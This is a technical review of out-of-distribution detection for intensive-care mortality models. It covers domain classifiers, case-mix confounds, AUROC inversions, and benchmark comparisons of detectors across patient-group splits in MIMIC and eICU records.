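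A second domain classifier, trained only on the model's outputs, can help locate the problem. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) point out in *MAGDiff* that a shift in the inputs need not strongly shift a classifier's output probabilities, because each layer of the network can lose information. If the domain classifier reaches 0.85 from the inputs but only 0.55 from the predicted risks of all five ensemble members, most of the difference has been lost before any entropy or standard deviation is computed, so changing the score's formula would help little.

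Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, found that domain classifiers separated ID from OOD images much better than several OOD scores did. The study audited 13 skin-lesion classifiers, each of which compresses an image to 16 numbers. The ID images came from ISIC, the collection used for training, and the OOD images came from another collection, PAD-UFES. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the 16 numbers, gave an average AUROC of 0.40, and nearest-neighbour distances gave 0.41 to 0.42. Domain classifiers trained on the same 16 numbers reached 0.72 to 0.81, so by the ceiling formula t must be at least 0.25 to 0.38.

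So the new images were different but not farther away: in the group of networks with the simplest training, their median squared Mahalanobis distance was 8.6, compared with 13.5 for ordinary test images. The networks also placed about 62% of the new images closest to the centre of the largest class, moles, compared with 53% of the ordinary ones. This case is somewhat special because the training procedure had used unlabelled PAD-UFES images to make the two collections harder to tell apart, but it shows that a distance score can have an AUROC near or below 0.5 even when the groups differ substantially.

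### Significant differences can be nearly useless for detection

The results of significance tests, such as the t-tests that Ulmer and colleagues used, depend on the number of patients, unlike the AUROC. These tests may therefore not be a good substitute for a domain classifier, although they seem to take less work.

If a feature is normally distributed and its mean is 0.1 standard deviations higher in the OOD group, a t-test with n patients per group gives a statistic of about 0.1 × √(n/2). Ranking patients by that feature gives an AUROC of Φ(0.1/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

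| Patients per group | Test statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| 20,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

With 2,000 patients per group, the p-value is below 0.002, yet the OOD patient ranks higher in only about 53% of pairs.

This makes the percentages of significantly different features in *Trust Issues* hard to interpret. For women, Ulmer and colleagues report 31% in the Boston records and 50% in eICU, although women make up 45% of patients in both. Sample size may explain some of this gap. The eICU data contain 1.8 times as many stays, which would raise every test statistic by about a third even if women and men differed by the same amount in both datasets.

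In eICU, 81% of the features differ significantly between planned admissions and other patients. But Ulmer and colleagues found the two groups mixed together in a two-dimensional plot, and suggest that this may be why density models struggled with such groups. That seems plausible, but groups that overlap in a two-dimensional projection can still be separable using all 588 inputs, so a domain classifier trained on those inputs would have been a stronger check.

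Small differences can add up when they occur in many features. If k independent features each shift by 0.1 standard deviations, the best score combines them all and reaches an AUROC of Φ(0.1√k/√2). That is 0.60 for 14 features, 0.76 for 100 and 0.96 for 588. But the 588 inputs in *Trust Issues* are far from independent, because they summarise only 14 measurements over overlapping time windows. So neither the share nor the number of significant features shows how well a score could separate the groups.

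A shift is also easier to detect in a group of patients than in a single patient. Chakraborty and colleagues use the fact that the total variation distance between whole samples grows with the number of observations in them. With a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, ranking batches of 400 patients by their average would give an AUROC of 0.92, so a hospital could notice a change in its intake without being able to tell which patients are new.

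### Case mix can imitate detection

Case mix, the proportions of low-risk and high-risk patients in a group, can produce a high AUROC even if the model is no less reliable on the OOD group. For example, a model might give every patient a risk of either 0.05 or 0.40, with entropies of 0.29 and 0.97 bits. If exactly 5% of the low-risk patients and 40% of the high-risk patients die in both the ID and OOD groups, the model is equally well calibrated on both.

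Suppose 20% of ID patients and 50% of OOD patients are high-risk. The OOD patient has the higher entropy when the OOD patient is high-risk and the ID patient is low-risk, which happens in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of pairs. In another 50% of pairs, both patients have the same risk, and each of these pairs counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. If only 5% of OOD patients are high-risk, the AUROC is 0.425.

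| Group | High-risk patients | Death rate | AUROC of entropy against the ID group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 20% | 12% | – |
| Sicker OOD group | 50% | 22.5% | 0.65 |
| Healthier OOD group | 5% | 6.75% | 0.425 |

The table would look the same if the model had been trained on all three groups. The sicker group ranks higher on entropy because more of its patients have uncertain outcomes, not because the group was absent from training.

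A domain classifier doesn't reveal this problem. If the groups differ only in their proportion of high-risk patients, the domain classifier also reaches an AUROC of 0.65 for the sicker group, so the entropy score appears to detect all of the difference between the groups. In a sense it does, because the input distributions differ, but the result doesn't show whether the model becomes less certain on patients it wasn't trained on.

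Scores based on disagreement between ensemble members are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but they can also change with case mix, even if the new patients are no less similar to the training data. Suppose the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale for every patient. On the probability scale, the standard deviation is roughly 0.5 × p(1 − p), which is 0.024 at a risk of 0.05 and 0.12 at a risk of 0.40. High-risk patients therefore get higher scores, and the AUROC for the sicker group is again 0.65. Mutual information, which is also meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, behaves the same way.

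One control is to compare each OOD patient only with ID patients whose predicted risk is about the same. In the invented example, the ensemble's disagreement would then give an AUROC of 0.5, which correctly shows that novelty has no effect.

Matching patients on the model's own predicted risk doesn't work as a control for entropy and MSP. With two outcomes, both scores depend only on that risk, so matched patients get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5 for any model and any pair of groups. A researcher can instead match on the risk predicted by a second model, trained on patients from both groups. The comparison then tests whether the first model is more uncertain about an OOD patient than about an ID patient with the same risk according to the second model.

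*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares a domain classifier's output to a propensity score, which in causal inference is the probability that a person receives a treatment given their characteristics. Statisticians often match people on propensity scores to make two groups comparable. Matching on the classifier's output here, rather than on risk alone, would remove every visible difference between the groups, including the ones a detector is supposed to find. The usual checks on propensity scores are still useful after matching on risk, particularly balance (whether the matched groups now have the same distribution of risk) and overlap (whether there are enough ID patients at each level of risk).

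The other control is to retrain the model with the left-out group included and compute the AUROC again on the same test patients. Suppose the original model gives 0.65. If the retrained model gives 0.64, the group's patients have more uncertain outcomes whether or not the model was trained on similar patients. If it gives 0.55, leaving the group out accounts for the 0.10 difference. The new training set must exclude the OOD test patients, and it should be the same size as the original so that the difference doesn't include the effect of having more data. For the age split, that means training on 4,200 patients of all ages instead of 4,200 younger ones.

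Medical statisticians make a similar comparison when they test a risk model on patients from elsewhere. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that the AUROC for predicting the outcome can change because the model's coefficients are wrong for the new patients or because the case mix is different. It compares the observed AUROC with the AUROC expected if the model were correct and with the AUROC after refitting the model to the new patients. In the invented example, the AUROC for predicting death is 0.77 in the ID group and 0.63 in the healthier OOD group, although every predicted risk is right in both. The AUROC is lower in the healthier group because it has so few high-risk patients that risk varies less from patient to patient.

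### Why AUROCs fall below 0.5

The healthier group's AUROC of 0.425 is below 0.5 because its cases are easier than those in training. Whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5 also depends on how the modellers treat rare outcomes. In the invented ID group, where 12% of patients die, weighting deaths as Meijerink and colleagues did would make each death count 7.3 times as much as a survival. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly multiplies the odds of death by 7.3, so it predicts 0.28 for a patient whose real risk is 0.05 and 0.83 for one whose real risk is 0.40. The entropies are now 0.85 and 0.66 bits, so the low-risk patients have the higher uncertainty. The AUROC for the sicker group falls from 0.65 to 0.35, although the patients are the same and the model ranks their risks in the same order.

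The AUROC of a distance score can fall below 0.5 when the ID group is varied and the OOD group is narrow and sits near the middle of it, because the OOD patients are then closer to the training mean than most ID patients are. For example, if a feature has a mean of 0 in both groups and a standard deviation of 1 in the ID group and 0.5 in the OOD group, ranking patients by their distance from the mean gives an AUROC of 0.30. Any of these effects could contribute to the low values reported for intensive-care patients.

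A researcher who gets an AUROC of 0.30 can't just reverse the score and report 0.70, because a hospital wouldn't know the right direction in advance. Reversing entropy would raise the healthier group's AUROC from 0.425 to 0.575, but it would lower the sicker group's from 0.65 to 0.35. Picking the better direction also makes worthless scores look useful. If a score is unrelated to the split and its AUROC has a standard error of 0.1, as it can with very few patients, reporting the larger of the two values gives 0.58 on average.

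A researcher can legitimately fix a reversed direction in advance, or choose it on some groups and test it on others. They could also decide beforehand to flag both unusually high and unusually low uncertainty, but they would have to test that separately as a new score.

### When the best direction depends on the group

In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) examined how often the direction of a score changes with the choice of left-out group. They used class splits of three ten-class image datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and Imagenette (a subset of ImageNet). In each run they left one class out, fitted a detector to unlabelled images of the other nine, and computed the AUROC with the left-out class as the anomaly.

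The three detectors were a nearest-neighbour distance, an isolation forest and the local outlier factor. An isolation forest scores an image by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest, and the local outlier factor compares the density around an image with the density around its neighbours. Each detector ran once on the raw pixels and once on the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder, with settings fixed in advance. Ten classes and three detectors give 30 AUROCs for each combination of dataset and representation.

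To predict where the results would be unstable, Ascárate and colleagues propose an index of neighbourhood leakage. For each image i, they find the k nearest other images and compute the share that belong to a different class:

ℓ(i) = (1/k) × number of the k nearest neighbours with a different label

The index is the average of ℓ(i) over all images. A value near 0 means each class occupies its own region, while a high value means the classes are mixed together. Computing it requires the class labels but no training.

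| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | AUROCs below 0.5 | AUROCs near 0.5 | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Codes | 0.23 | 23% | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Codes | 0.79 | 50% | 3% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | Codes | 0.84 | 50% | 33% | 0.63 |

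Direction instability is the share of left-out classes that do not follow the more common direction. Classes with an AUROC near 0.5 count as following neither direction. The value of 0.50 on CIFAR-10 means that only half of the left-out classes followed the more common direction.

The evidence of inversion is clearest for the CIFAR-10 codes. Half of their AUROCs are below 0.5 and almost none are close to it, so chance can't explain the low values. On Imagenette, many AUROCs are close to 0.5, so some of the apparent inversions may be tiny.

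The evidence for the index itself is weaker. The six leakage values form two clusters, one around 0.24 and the other around 0.8, so the comparison mostly shows that Fashion-MNIST differs from the two photographic datasets. Within Fashion-MNIST, the codes have slightly lower leakage than the pixels but far more inversions. The index is also an average over the whole dataset, so it can't be used to predict which class will be inverted.

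Ascárate and colleagues argue that a better detector wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because raising the AUROC for one left-out class doesn't show that the score has a consistent meaning when the next anomaly is unknown. This holds for detectors adjusted to each class, but it doesn't rule out a single detector that scores well on all ten classes with the direction of its score fixed in advance. Raw pixels and simple codes are poor representations of photographs, and a better representation might reduce the leakage.

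The geometric explanation also applies to feature-based splits of patient data. A general intensive-care population is a broad mixture, and a left-out group such as planned admissions may well lie inside it, so distance scores can change direction from one group to the next. The advice to test many left-out groups and report how often the direction changes applies here too, because a single split can't show whether the direction is stable, even if the AUROC is high.

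However, leakage values for a two-group split can't be compared directly with those for CIFAR-10, because the leakage under complete mixing depends on the number and sizes of the groups. With ten equally large classes, as in CIFAR-10, complete mixing gives a leakage of 0.90. With two groups, it gives 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of patients in the OOD group. That is 0.48 for the age split, where the OOD group has 4,000 of 10,000 patients, but only 0.095 if the OOD group makes up 5% of the dataset. In that smaller case, a leakage of 0.09 would mean that the patients are almost completely mixed, even though it would look low next to the CIFAR-10 values.

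The study's inversion rates don't apply to the uncertainty of models that predict outcomes, because the study tested novelty detectors on images. An inversion also means something different for these models. A novelty detector that ranks a left-out class of images as more normal than the training classes has failed at its only task. But a mortality model may be right to be more certain about a healthier group, as in the invented example with an AUROC of 0.425, where every predicted risk was correct.

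## Feature-based splits in intensive-care records

Four studies published between 2020 and 2023 made feature-based splits a common test for intensive-care models. Giovanni Cinà co-wrote all four, and three use records from the same Boston hospital, so any agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups would be.

| Study | Records | Cohort | Inputs | Detectors |
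|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meijerink and colleagues, 2020 | MIMIC-III | 21,139 stays | 714 | Entropy from three predictive models; a variational autoencoder |
| Ulmer and colleagues, 2020 | MIMIC-III; eICU | 21,139 stays; 38,072 stays | 588 | Up to three scores from each of eight predictive models; two density models |
| Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2021 | AmsterdamUMC | 15,753 patients | 56 | Six density models |
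| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2023 | eICU; MIMIC-IV | 54,826 patients; 18,180 patients | Statistics of 14 and 9 measurements, plus fixed variables | Seven density models; 17 scores on each of three predictive models |

The Boston and eICU studies all predicted mortality for adults who spent at least 48 hours in intensive care. The Amsterdam study instead predicted whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge.

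### Entropy against an autoencoder

Meijerink and colleagues compared their variational autoencoder with three predictive models: their ensemble of five neural networks, a single network with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, and a set of five logistic regressions, each fitted to a sample drawn with replacement from the training data. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. MC dropout leaves it on afterwards, so predictions for the same patient vary slightly, and the researchers averaged 100 of them. For all three models, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the average prediction.

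The groups that Meijerink and colleagues removed included both types of admission, both sexes, four ethnic groups and five diagnoses. The autoencoder had an AUROC above 0.5 for every group. The predictive models stayed close to 0.5 for most groups, with two clear exceptions. Their uncertainty was higher for emergency patients after training on planned admissions, and lower for planned admissions after training on emergencies. The autoencoder's lead was largest for sex, ethnicity and admission type. All four methods did about equally well on the diagnoses. Meijerink and colleagues take this as a sign that new illnesses may be especially hard to detect in tabular data.

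The same ranking of patients could produce both exceptions, the apparent success in one direction and the apparent failure in the other. Only 3.4% of the planned patients died, against 14.8% of the emergency patients, and the training procedure gave each death extra weight. Suppose a typical planned patient has a true risk of 1% and a typical emergency patient one of 5%. If each model fits its weighted data perfectly, the model trained on planned admissions gives the planned patient an entropy of 0.77 bits and the emergency patient 0.97. The model trained on emergencies gives them 0.31 and 0.78 bits. The emergency patient has the higher entropy whichever group the model was trained on.

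Reversing a split is therefore a useful way to check whether a score depends on the training data. If a score only ranks patients by a fixed property, such as how sick they are, and its AUROC is above 0.5 in one direction, it must be below 0.5 in the other. The autoencoder's AUROC was above 0.5 in both directions for admission type and for sex, so its score must have depended at least partly on which patients it was trained on. The entropy scores give no evidence of this for admission type.

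### More methods and a second dataset

Ulmer and colleagues asked the same question with more methods and added eICU. Their predictive models were:

- a logistic regression, a single neural network, and a version of that network with its probabilities recalibrated after training
- a network with MC dropout, and one trained with Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a probability distribution for each weight
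- an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble whose members each saw a different sample of the data, and an "anchored" ensemble, which pulls each member's weights towards a different random point to keep the members diverse

The study computed MSP and entropy from the single models, and entropy, standard deviation and mutual information from the others, so it could test whether scores meant to capture epistemic uncertainty do better. The density models were a plain autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis. All results are averages over five runs.

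Newborns in the Boston records were the only group that either the density models or the uncertainty scores recognised as out-of-distribution. On the other groups, the density models usually failed less badly. The difference was starkest for planned admissions, where the predictive models again did much worse.

The success with newborns is weak evidence that the scores can detect unfamiliar adults. Ulmer and colleagues report that planned admissions make up 13.43% of the Boston cohort, which contains only adults, and emergency admissions 86.57%. These shares add up to 100%, so the roughly 3,100 newborns must come from outside the cohort. A healthy newborn's heart beats roughly 120 to 160 times a minute, and its blood pressure would be dangerously low in an adult. These differences make newborns easy to distinguish from adults even though age wasn't among the inputs.

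The two 2020 studies disagree about emergency patients. Meijerink and colleagues found them the easiest group to detect with predictive uncertainty, while the later study by Ulmer and colleagues reports that its models were barely as good as random guessing. Both used the same 21,139 stays, but the later study had 14 clinical variables instead of 17, tuned its networks separately, and describes no extra weighting of deaths, and any of these differences could matter. Case mix alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Emergency patients should have higher entropy than planned ones even without weighting if the model recognises their higher risk, but a model trained on planned admissions has seen very few deaths and may not recognise it. The result for one detector and one group can change with modelling choices unrelated to the patients.

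### Welch's t-test and the choice of groups

The Welch's t-tests that Ulmer and colleagues ran on their groups compare a feature's mean in the removed group with its mean in the remaining training patients:

t = (m_ood − m_id) / √(s²_ood / n_ood + s²_id / n_id)

Here m is the mean, s the standard deviation and n the number of patients. The standard t-test assumes that the feature has the same variance in both groups. Welch's version drops this assumption, so it suits comparisons such as one between a fairly uniform group of planned admissions and a large, mixed group of emergencies. With groups of this size, t has to be above about 2.6 or below about −2.6 for p < 0.01.

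Suppose the average heart rate is 84 with a standard deviation of 12 among 2,840 planned patients, and 88 with a standard deviation of 16 among 12,800 emergency patients. Then t = −4 / √(144/2,840 + 256/12,800), or about −15. This feature counts as different, and a feature with a t of 2.7 would count equally, because the summary is only the share of features that pass the threshold. If a group were a random sample of patients, about 1% of the features, or six of the 588, would pass by chance.

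| Removed group | Features that differ, MIMIC-III | Features that differ, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | – |
| Planned admissions | 64% | 81% |
| Acute or unspecified renal failure | 57% | 75% |
| Black or African American patients | 51% | 52% |
| Hypertension with complications | 51% | 39% |
| Epilepsy and convulsions | 40% | 60% |
| Thyroid disorders | 39% | 39% |
| White patients | 33% | 52% |

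All the groups pass this check easily. Ulmer and colleagues point out that newborns, the only group their models detected, also have the highest percentage of differing features. This is true within the Boston data, but planned admissions and renal-failure patients in eICU have even higher percentages, and the models failed to detect either group. Some of that difference comes from the larger eICU cohort. Even so, the percentages don't support a rule that detection starts to work once enough features differ.

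Ulmer and colleagues suggest that which features differ also matters, because a predictive model learns to rely on some more than others. This seems right for uncertainty scores, since a shift in a feature that barely affects the predicted risk of death will barely affect the entropy, however significant the shift is.

### The Amsterdam guidelines

By 2021, hospitals had evidence that detectors often fail but little advice on choosing one. Zadorozhny and colleagues proposed a procedure for a hospital to follow with its own data:

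1. Prefer a density model to predictive uncertainty, because classifiers can be confident in regions where they had no training data.
2. Check how many inputs are categorical. Many density models expect continuous values and handle categories poorly.
3. Consider the number of inputs and patients. Kernel density estimators, which build a density from a small bump around each training example, deteriorate quickly as inputs are added. The local outlier factor becomes slow and memory-hungry as patients are added.
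4. Monitor the scores of the rarer outcome class. If few patients in training died or were readmitted, the detector may mistake similar patients for OOD ones.
5. Build OOD groups from fixed criteria, changeable criteria and new or rare diseases, using already excluded patients where there are enough of them.
6. Look at which features drive the novelty scores, both by splitting on a known feature and by having clinicians inspect the patients with the highest scores.
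7. Time the detector on a single patient, including the explanation of the score if staff will see it.

The fourth step addresses a conflict that the other studies mostly don't. The patients who are most important for a mortality model to identify are often unusual, so a detector that withholds predictions for them might score well on an OOD test and still make the model less useful.

Zadorozhny and colleagues tried the procedure on Amsterdam intensive-care data with an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, probabilistic principal component analysis, the local outlier factor, a normalising flow and DUE. A normalising flow learns reversible transformations that turn the training data into a normal distribution, so it can calculate the density of any input. DUE combines a neural network that roughly preserves distances between patients with a Gaussian process, whose standard deviation should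 increase with distance from the training data.

The flow did best overall. In the length-of-stay test, it almost perfectly separated patients on their last day from those with four or five days left. Its AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart or raise blood pressure, and above 0.90 for COVID-19 patients, for whom both autoencoders and principal component analysis were above 0.70. DUE was the only method whose AUROC didn't improve steadily with distance from discharge.

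These AUROCs are far higher than the near-chance results for most patient groups in the two 2020 studies, but the groups were much easier to detect. The familiar data came from patients eligible for a discharge model, and the OOD groups were mostly patients too sick for one. They were on a ventilator or a kidney machine, received norepinephrine, or had died in intensive care. In the discharge test, most detectors detected patients who had died more easily than patients transferred to another hospital's intensive care, which Zadorozhny and colleagues find reassuring. This result fits the idea that the scores rise with severity of illness. None of the reported tests defines a group by a fixed criterion such as age or race, which is the first kind of group in the guidelines and the kind on which the Boston detectors had performed poorly.

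Two of the groups could also be detected by clues other than the intended difference. The inputs don't include whether a patient is on a ventilator, but they do include tidal volume, the amount of air moved in each breath, which staff usually read from the ventilator. The COVID-19 patients came from the same intensive-care unit as the others, but their data came from a separate national collection. The hospital's public dataset covers 2003 to 2016, so years of changes in treatment and record-keeping may separate the pandemic patients from the rest. The flow also exceeded 0.90 for the 140 patients who were only suspected of having COVID-19. They may have been just as ill, with similar symptoms, or the flow may have partly detected that their records were later.

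Every detector scored a patient in well under a second, so speed mattered mainly for explanations. Computing SHAP values for one patient took about 1.8 seconds with the plain autoencoder or principal component analysis, 24 seconds with the flow and 68 seconds with the local outlier factor.

The guidelines do not specify how to choose a detector from the results of several tests. Zadorozhny and colleagues favoured the flow and the variational autoencoder because both did consistently well on the Amsterdam groups. They knew that flows sometimes assign a higher density to OOD images than to familiar ones, but suspected this happens less with tabular data. A benchmark published two years later gave a clear counterexample.

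### Fifty-eight detectors on eight splits

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested seven density models and 17 post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from an already trained predictive model. They applied each post-hoc detector to three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain feed-forward network; a ResNet, which adds shortcuts around its layers; and an FT-Transformer, which uses attention to relate the input columns to each other. This gave 7 + 17 × 3 = 58 detectors.

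The tests used four splits of eICU and four of MIMIC-IV. In each split, the in-distribution (ID) group is used for training, and all other patients in the dataset are out-of-distribution (OOD). The table gives the AUROCs of four detectors and the range across all 58 detectors.

| Dataset | ID group | Variational autoencoder | Normalising flow | MSP, MLP | MSP, transformer | Range of all 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
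| eICU | Over 70 | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.463 | 0.481 | 0.444–0.517 |
| eICU | Women | 0.507 | 0.486 | 0.522 | 0.551 | 0.429–0.551 |
| eICU | White | 0.554 | 0.611 | 0.471 | 0.484 | 0.443–0.611 |
| eICU | African American | 0.473 | 0.483 | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.451–0.569 |
| MIMIC-IV | Over 70 | 0.570 | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.534 | 0.471–0.570 |
| MIMIC-IV | Women | 0.502 | 0.482 | 0.471 | 0.464 | 0.463–0.521 |
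| MIMIC-IV | Surgery on day of admission | 0.632 | 0.440 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.426–0.633 |
| MIMIC-IV | Cardiac vascular unit | 0.797 | 0.318 | 0.660 | 0.776 | 0.318–0.797 |

The last row comes from a split on first care unit, the ward where the patient's intensive care began. This is the only split on which any detector's AUROC gets close to 0.8. On the age and sex splits, no detector exceeds 0.57 in either dataset.

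How well a detector appears to work depends on the split. Testing the variational autoencoder only on care units would suggest that it works fairly well, while testing it only on sex would suggest that it is useless. The ranking of detectors also changes. The normalising flow ranks first of all 58 when trained on white patients and last when trained on the cardiac unit. MSP on the MLP beats the autoencoder when trained on African American patients but is far behind it on care units.

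Averaging over the splits would hide most of this. The autoencoder's mean AUROC is 0.57 over the eight rows but 0.53 without the care-unit split. A researcher could therefore make a detector look noticeably better by adding one or two easy splits to the test suite.

The flow's AUROC of 0.318 means that it scored the cardiac patients as more unusual than the unfamiliar patients in 68% of pairs, even though it had trained on cardiac patients. This result contradicts the hope that flows would largely avoid this problem on tabular data. Overlap between the two groups can't explain it, because by the ceiling formula the autoencoder's AUROC of 0.797 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.36 between them.

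Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.797 would make a poor alarm on the ward. To flag 95% of the unfamiliar patients, the autoencoder also has to flag an average of 72% of the familiar cardiac patients, compared with 95% for a score with no information.

### What the cardiac unit makes easy

Patients in a cardiac vascular unit are often recovering from heart surgery, so they probably resemble each other more than patients in a general unit do. Training on such a narrow group makes OOD patients easier to detect, since most other patients fall outside it. The benchmark doesn't include the opposite split, which would train on all the other units and treat the cardiac patients as OOD. Many of the cardiac patients might lie well inside that more varied training population, so the AUROC could be much lower.

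Narrowness can't fully explain why some groups are easier to detect, because patients who have surgery on the day they are admitted should also be a fairly uniform group, and the best AUROC for them is 0.633. A care unit may be easier to detect because it has its own monitoring routines as well as its own patients. The inputs include how many times staff recorded each measurement, so a detector could recognise a unit partly from how often its nurses record a temperature.

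Case mix could also contribute, particularly to the results for MSP. If fewer patients die in the cardiac unit than elsewhere, the OOD patients will tend to have higher predicted risks and therefore higher uncertainty. A network that predicts death better would then separate the two groups more clearly, even if it were no better at detecting unfamiliar patients. The transformer predicted death better than the MLP in MIMIC-IV, so its higher AUROC for MSP (0.776 against 0.660) doesn't necessarily mean that it detects unfamiliar patients better. Comparing patients with similar risks in different units would help to settle this.

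The two ethnicity splits allow a rough version of the reversal check. In the eICU cohort of Ulmer and colleagues, 77% of patients were white and 12% were Black or African American, so when African American patients are the ID group, nearly nine in ten of the OOD patients are white. The autoencoder gives non-white patients slightly higher scores after training on white patients (AUROC 0.554), but it gives the mostly white remainder slightly lower scores after training on African American patients (0.473). MSP on the MLP shows the opposite pattern, with AUROCs of 0.471 and 0.568. Each score seems to rank white patients on the same side whichever group the model was trained on. We would expect this if the scores reflected a fixed property of the patients, such as their average risk or how typical their measurements are, rather than unfamiliarity. The effects are small and the two splits aren't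 exact opposites, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### How the benchmark changed the earlier advice

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that post-hoc detectors that use distances, such as the Mahalanobis distance inside a trained network, can compete with density models. This qualifies the impression left by Ulmer and colleagues and Zadorozhny and colleagues that density models are the better choice for medical tables. On the care-unit split, the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.68 on the MLP, 0.74 on the ResNet and 0.78 on the transformer.

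The transformer helped simple uncertainty scores as well. Its MSP result on the care-unit split had a standard deviation of 0.037 across runs, so its 0.021 gap from the variational autoencoder could be noise. This wasn't true of the older architectures or of the harder splits, where no architecture helps much. The choice of network can matter a lot for nearest-neighbour distance. With the same patients and formula, its AUROC on the care-unit split was 0.79 on the transformer, 0.73 on the MLP and 0.58 on the ResNet.

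*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) later tested a new detector on two of the benchmark's eICU splits, the age split and the split with white patients as ID. The detector uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which passes each input variable through its own adjustable curves. Training changes a curve only near the values that occur in the training data. To score a patient, the detector runs the patient's data through the trained network and an untrained copy and compares the outputs of the curves. If most of the outputs barely differ, the patient's data probably lie where there was little or no training data, so the patient counts as OOD.

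Because each curve in this design receives one input, the basic detector catches unusual values but can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, a weakness that matters for patient records. To address this, Canevaro and colleagues divide the training data into clusters and fit a separate network to each. They report better average AUROCs than earlier methods on all seven of their benchmarks, three of them medical. These averages cover both near and far OOD data, however, so they don't by themselves show that unfamiliar age groups have become easy to detect.

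Canevaro and colleagues also state that the benchmark's procedure removes the feature used for the split, which the original description leaves unclear. If the original experiments also removed it, the detectors with near-random results on age had no age column to use.

Researchers still divide intensive-care patients by admission type, and not only for OOD detection. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) treats emergency, elective and urgent admissions in MIMIC-IV as three separate data sources, with 21,669, 3,464 and 746 records, on the grounds that the patients' circumstances are vastly different. This is plausible, and the groups' racial composition also differs (78% of the elective patients are white, but only 51% of the urgent ones). Yet the best of the 58 detectors reached an AUROC of just 0.633 on a similar split. There can be good clinical reasons to regard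 two groups as different domains even when the available measurements or detectors hardly separate them.

### Overlapping groups or weak detectors

Azizmalayeri and colleagues accept that overlap might explain the weak results on feature-based splits, but they note that their detectors also struggled when they multiplied a feature by ten, a change that leaves little doubt that the data differ. They conclude that the detectors have ample room for improvement. The multiplication experiment shows that the detectors have weaknesses, but not how much those weaknesses contribute to the poor result on age.

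The eICU inputs include height, which alone should separate male and female patients well. In the general population, men are about 14 cm taller than women on average, with a standard deviation of around 7 cm within each sex, so ranking patients by height should give an AUROC of about Φ(14 / (7√2)) = 0.92. Recording errors would lower this somewhat, but the two groups clearly don't overlap enough to explain why the best of 58 detectors reached only 0.551 on the sex split.

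Detectors can miss such an obvious difference because chance variation in hundreds of other columns can hide it. eICU has about 590 input columns, and a distance score adds up how unusual the patient is on all of them. If the columns were independent and standardised on the women in the training set, the women's squared distance from the mean would average 590. The average man is two standard deviations taller than the average woman, which adds 4 to his squared distance. But chance variation in the other columns gives the difference between two patients' squared distances a standard deviation of about 49. The AUROC would then be Φ(4/49), or 0.53. Real columns are correlated, so this is only an approximation, but the observed values are similar: 0.510 for the autoencoder, 0.512 for probabilistic principal component analysis and 0.531 for the local outlier factor.

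Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the alarm. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, which cites the benchmark, criticises detectors that use only the inputs for being unable to distinguish shifts in variables that matter for prediction from shifts in variables that don't. A detector that flagged every man because of his height would have an excellent AUROC, but if height has little bearing on whether a patient survives, most of its warnings would be pointless.

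The MIMIC-IV inputs don't include height or weight, and the split on sex gives an AUROC of at most 0.521. Overlap is a more reasonable explanation there, though it isn't proven. Age is harder to judge in both datasets. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the near-random results in eICU partly to its diversity, since it combines patients from many hospitals. The autoencoder's AUROC on age is higher in MIMIC-IV (0.570) than in eICU (0.501), but the datasets also differ in their measurements and number of patients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

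The poor performance of all 58 detectors on age isn't strong evidence of overlap either. None of them learned from labelled examples of the younger patients, so they could all have missed the same difference, as they apparently did with height. A domain classifier trained on patients from both age groups, without the age column, would be a much better test, and both datasets contain the data required to train one.

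## Multiplying one feature: confidence far from the training data

Researchers can avoid the problem of overlapping groups by altering the records. They pick one input column at random and multiply it by a constant in every test record, to imitate a faulty sensor, a software bug or a typing error. They then compute the AUROC with the altered records as OOD and the originals as ID. They repeat this with other columns and average the results, because some columns affect the model much more than others.

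All the Boston and eICU studies ran some version of this test on their mortality models. Meijerink and colleagues multiplied 30 columns, one at a time, by factors that included 10 and 1,000. Ulmer and colleagues used 100 columns and factors from 10 to 10,000. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also used 100 columns, with factors of 10, 100 and 1,000, and averaged the results over five training runs.

### Values that hardly move

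Multiplication changes most records drastically, but not all. Ulmer and colleagues standardised each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the factor multiplies a patient's distance from the mean. If the average heart rate is 86 with a standard deviation of 15, multiplying by 10 turns 116 into 386 and 71 into an impossible −64. But it turns 87 into 96, which is ordinary. In a normally distributed column, 16% of values stay within two standard deviations of the mean after multiplying by 10, and 1.6% after multiplying by 100.

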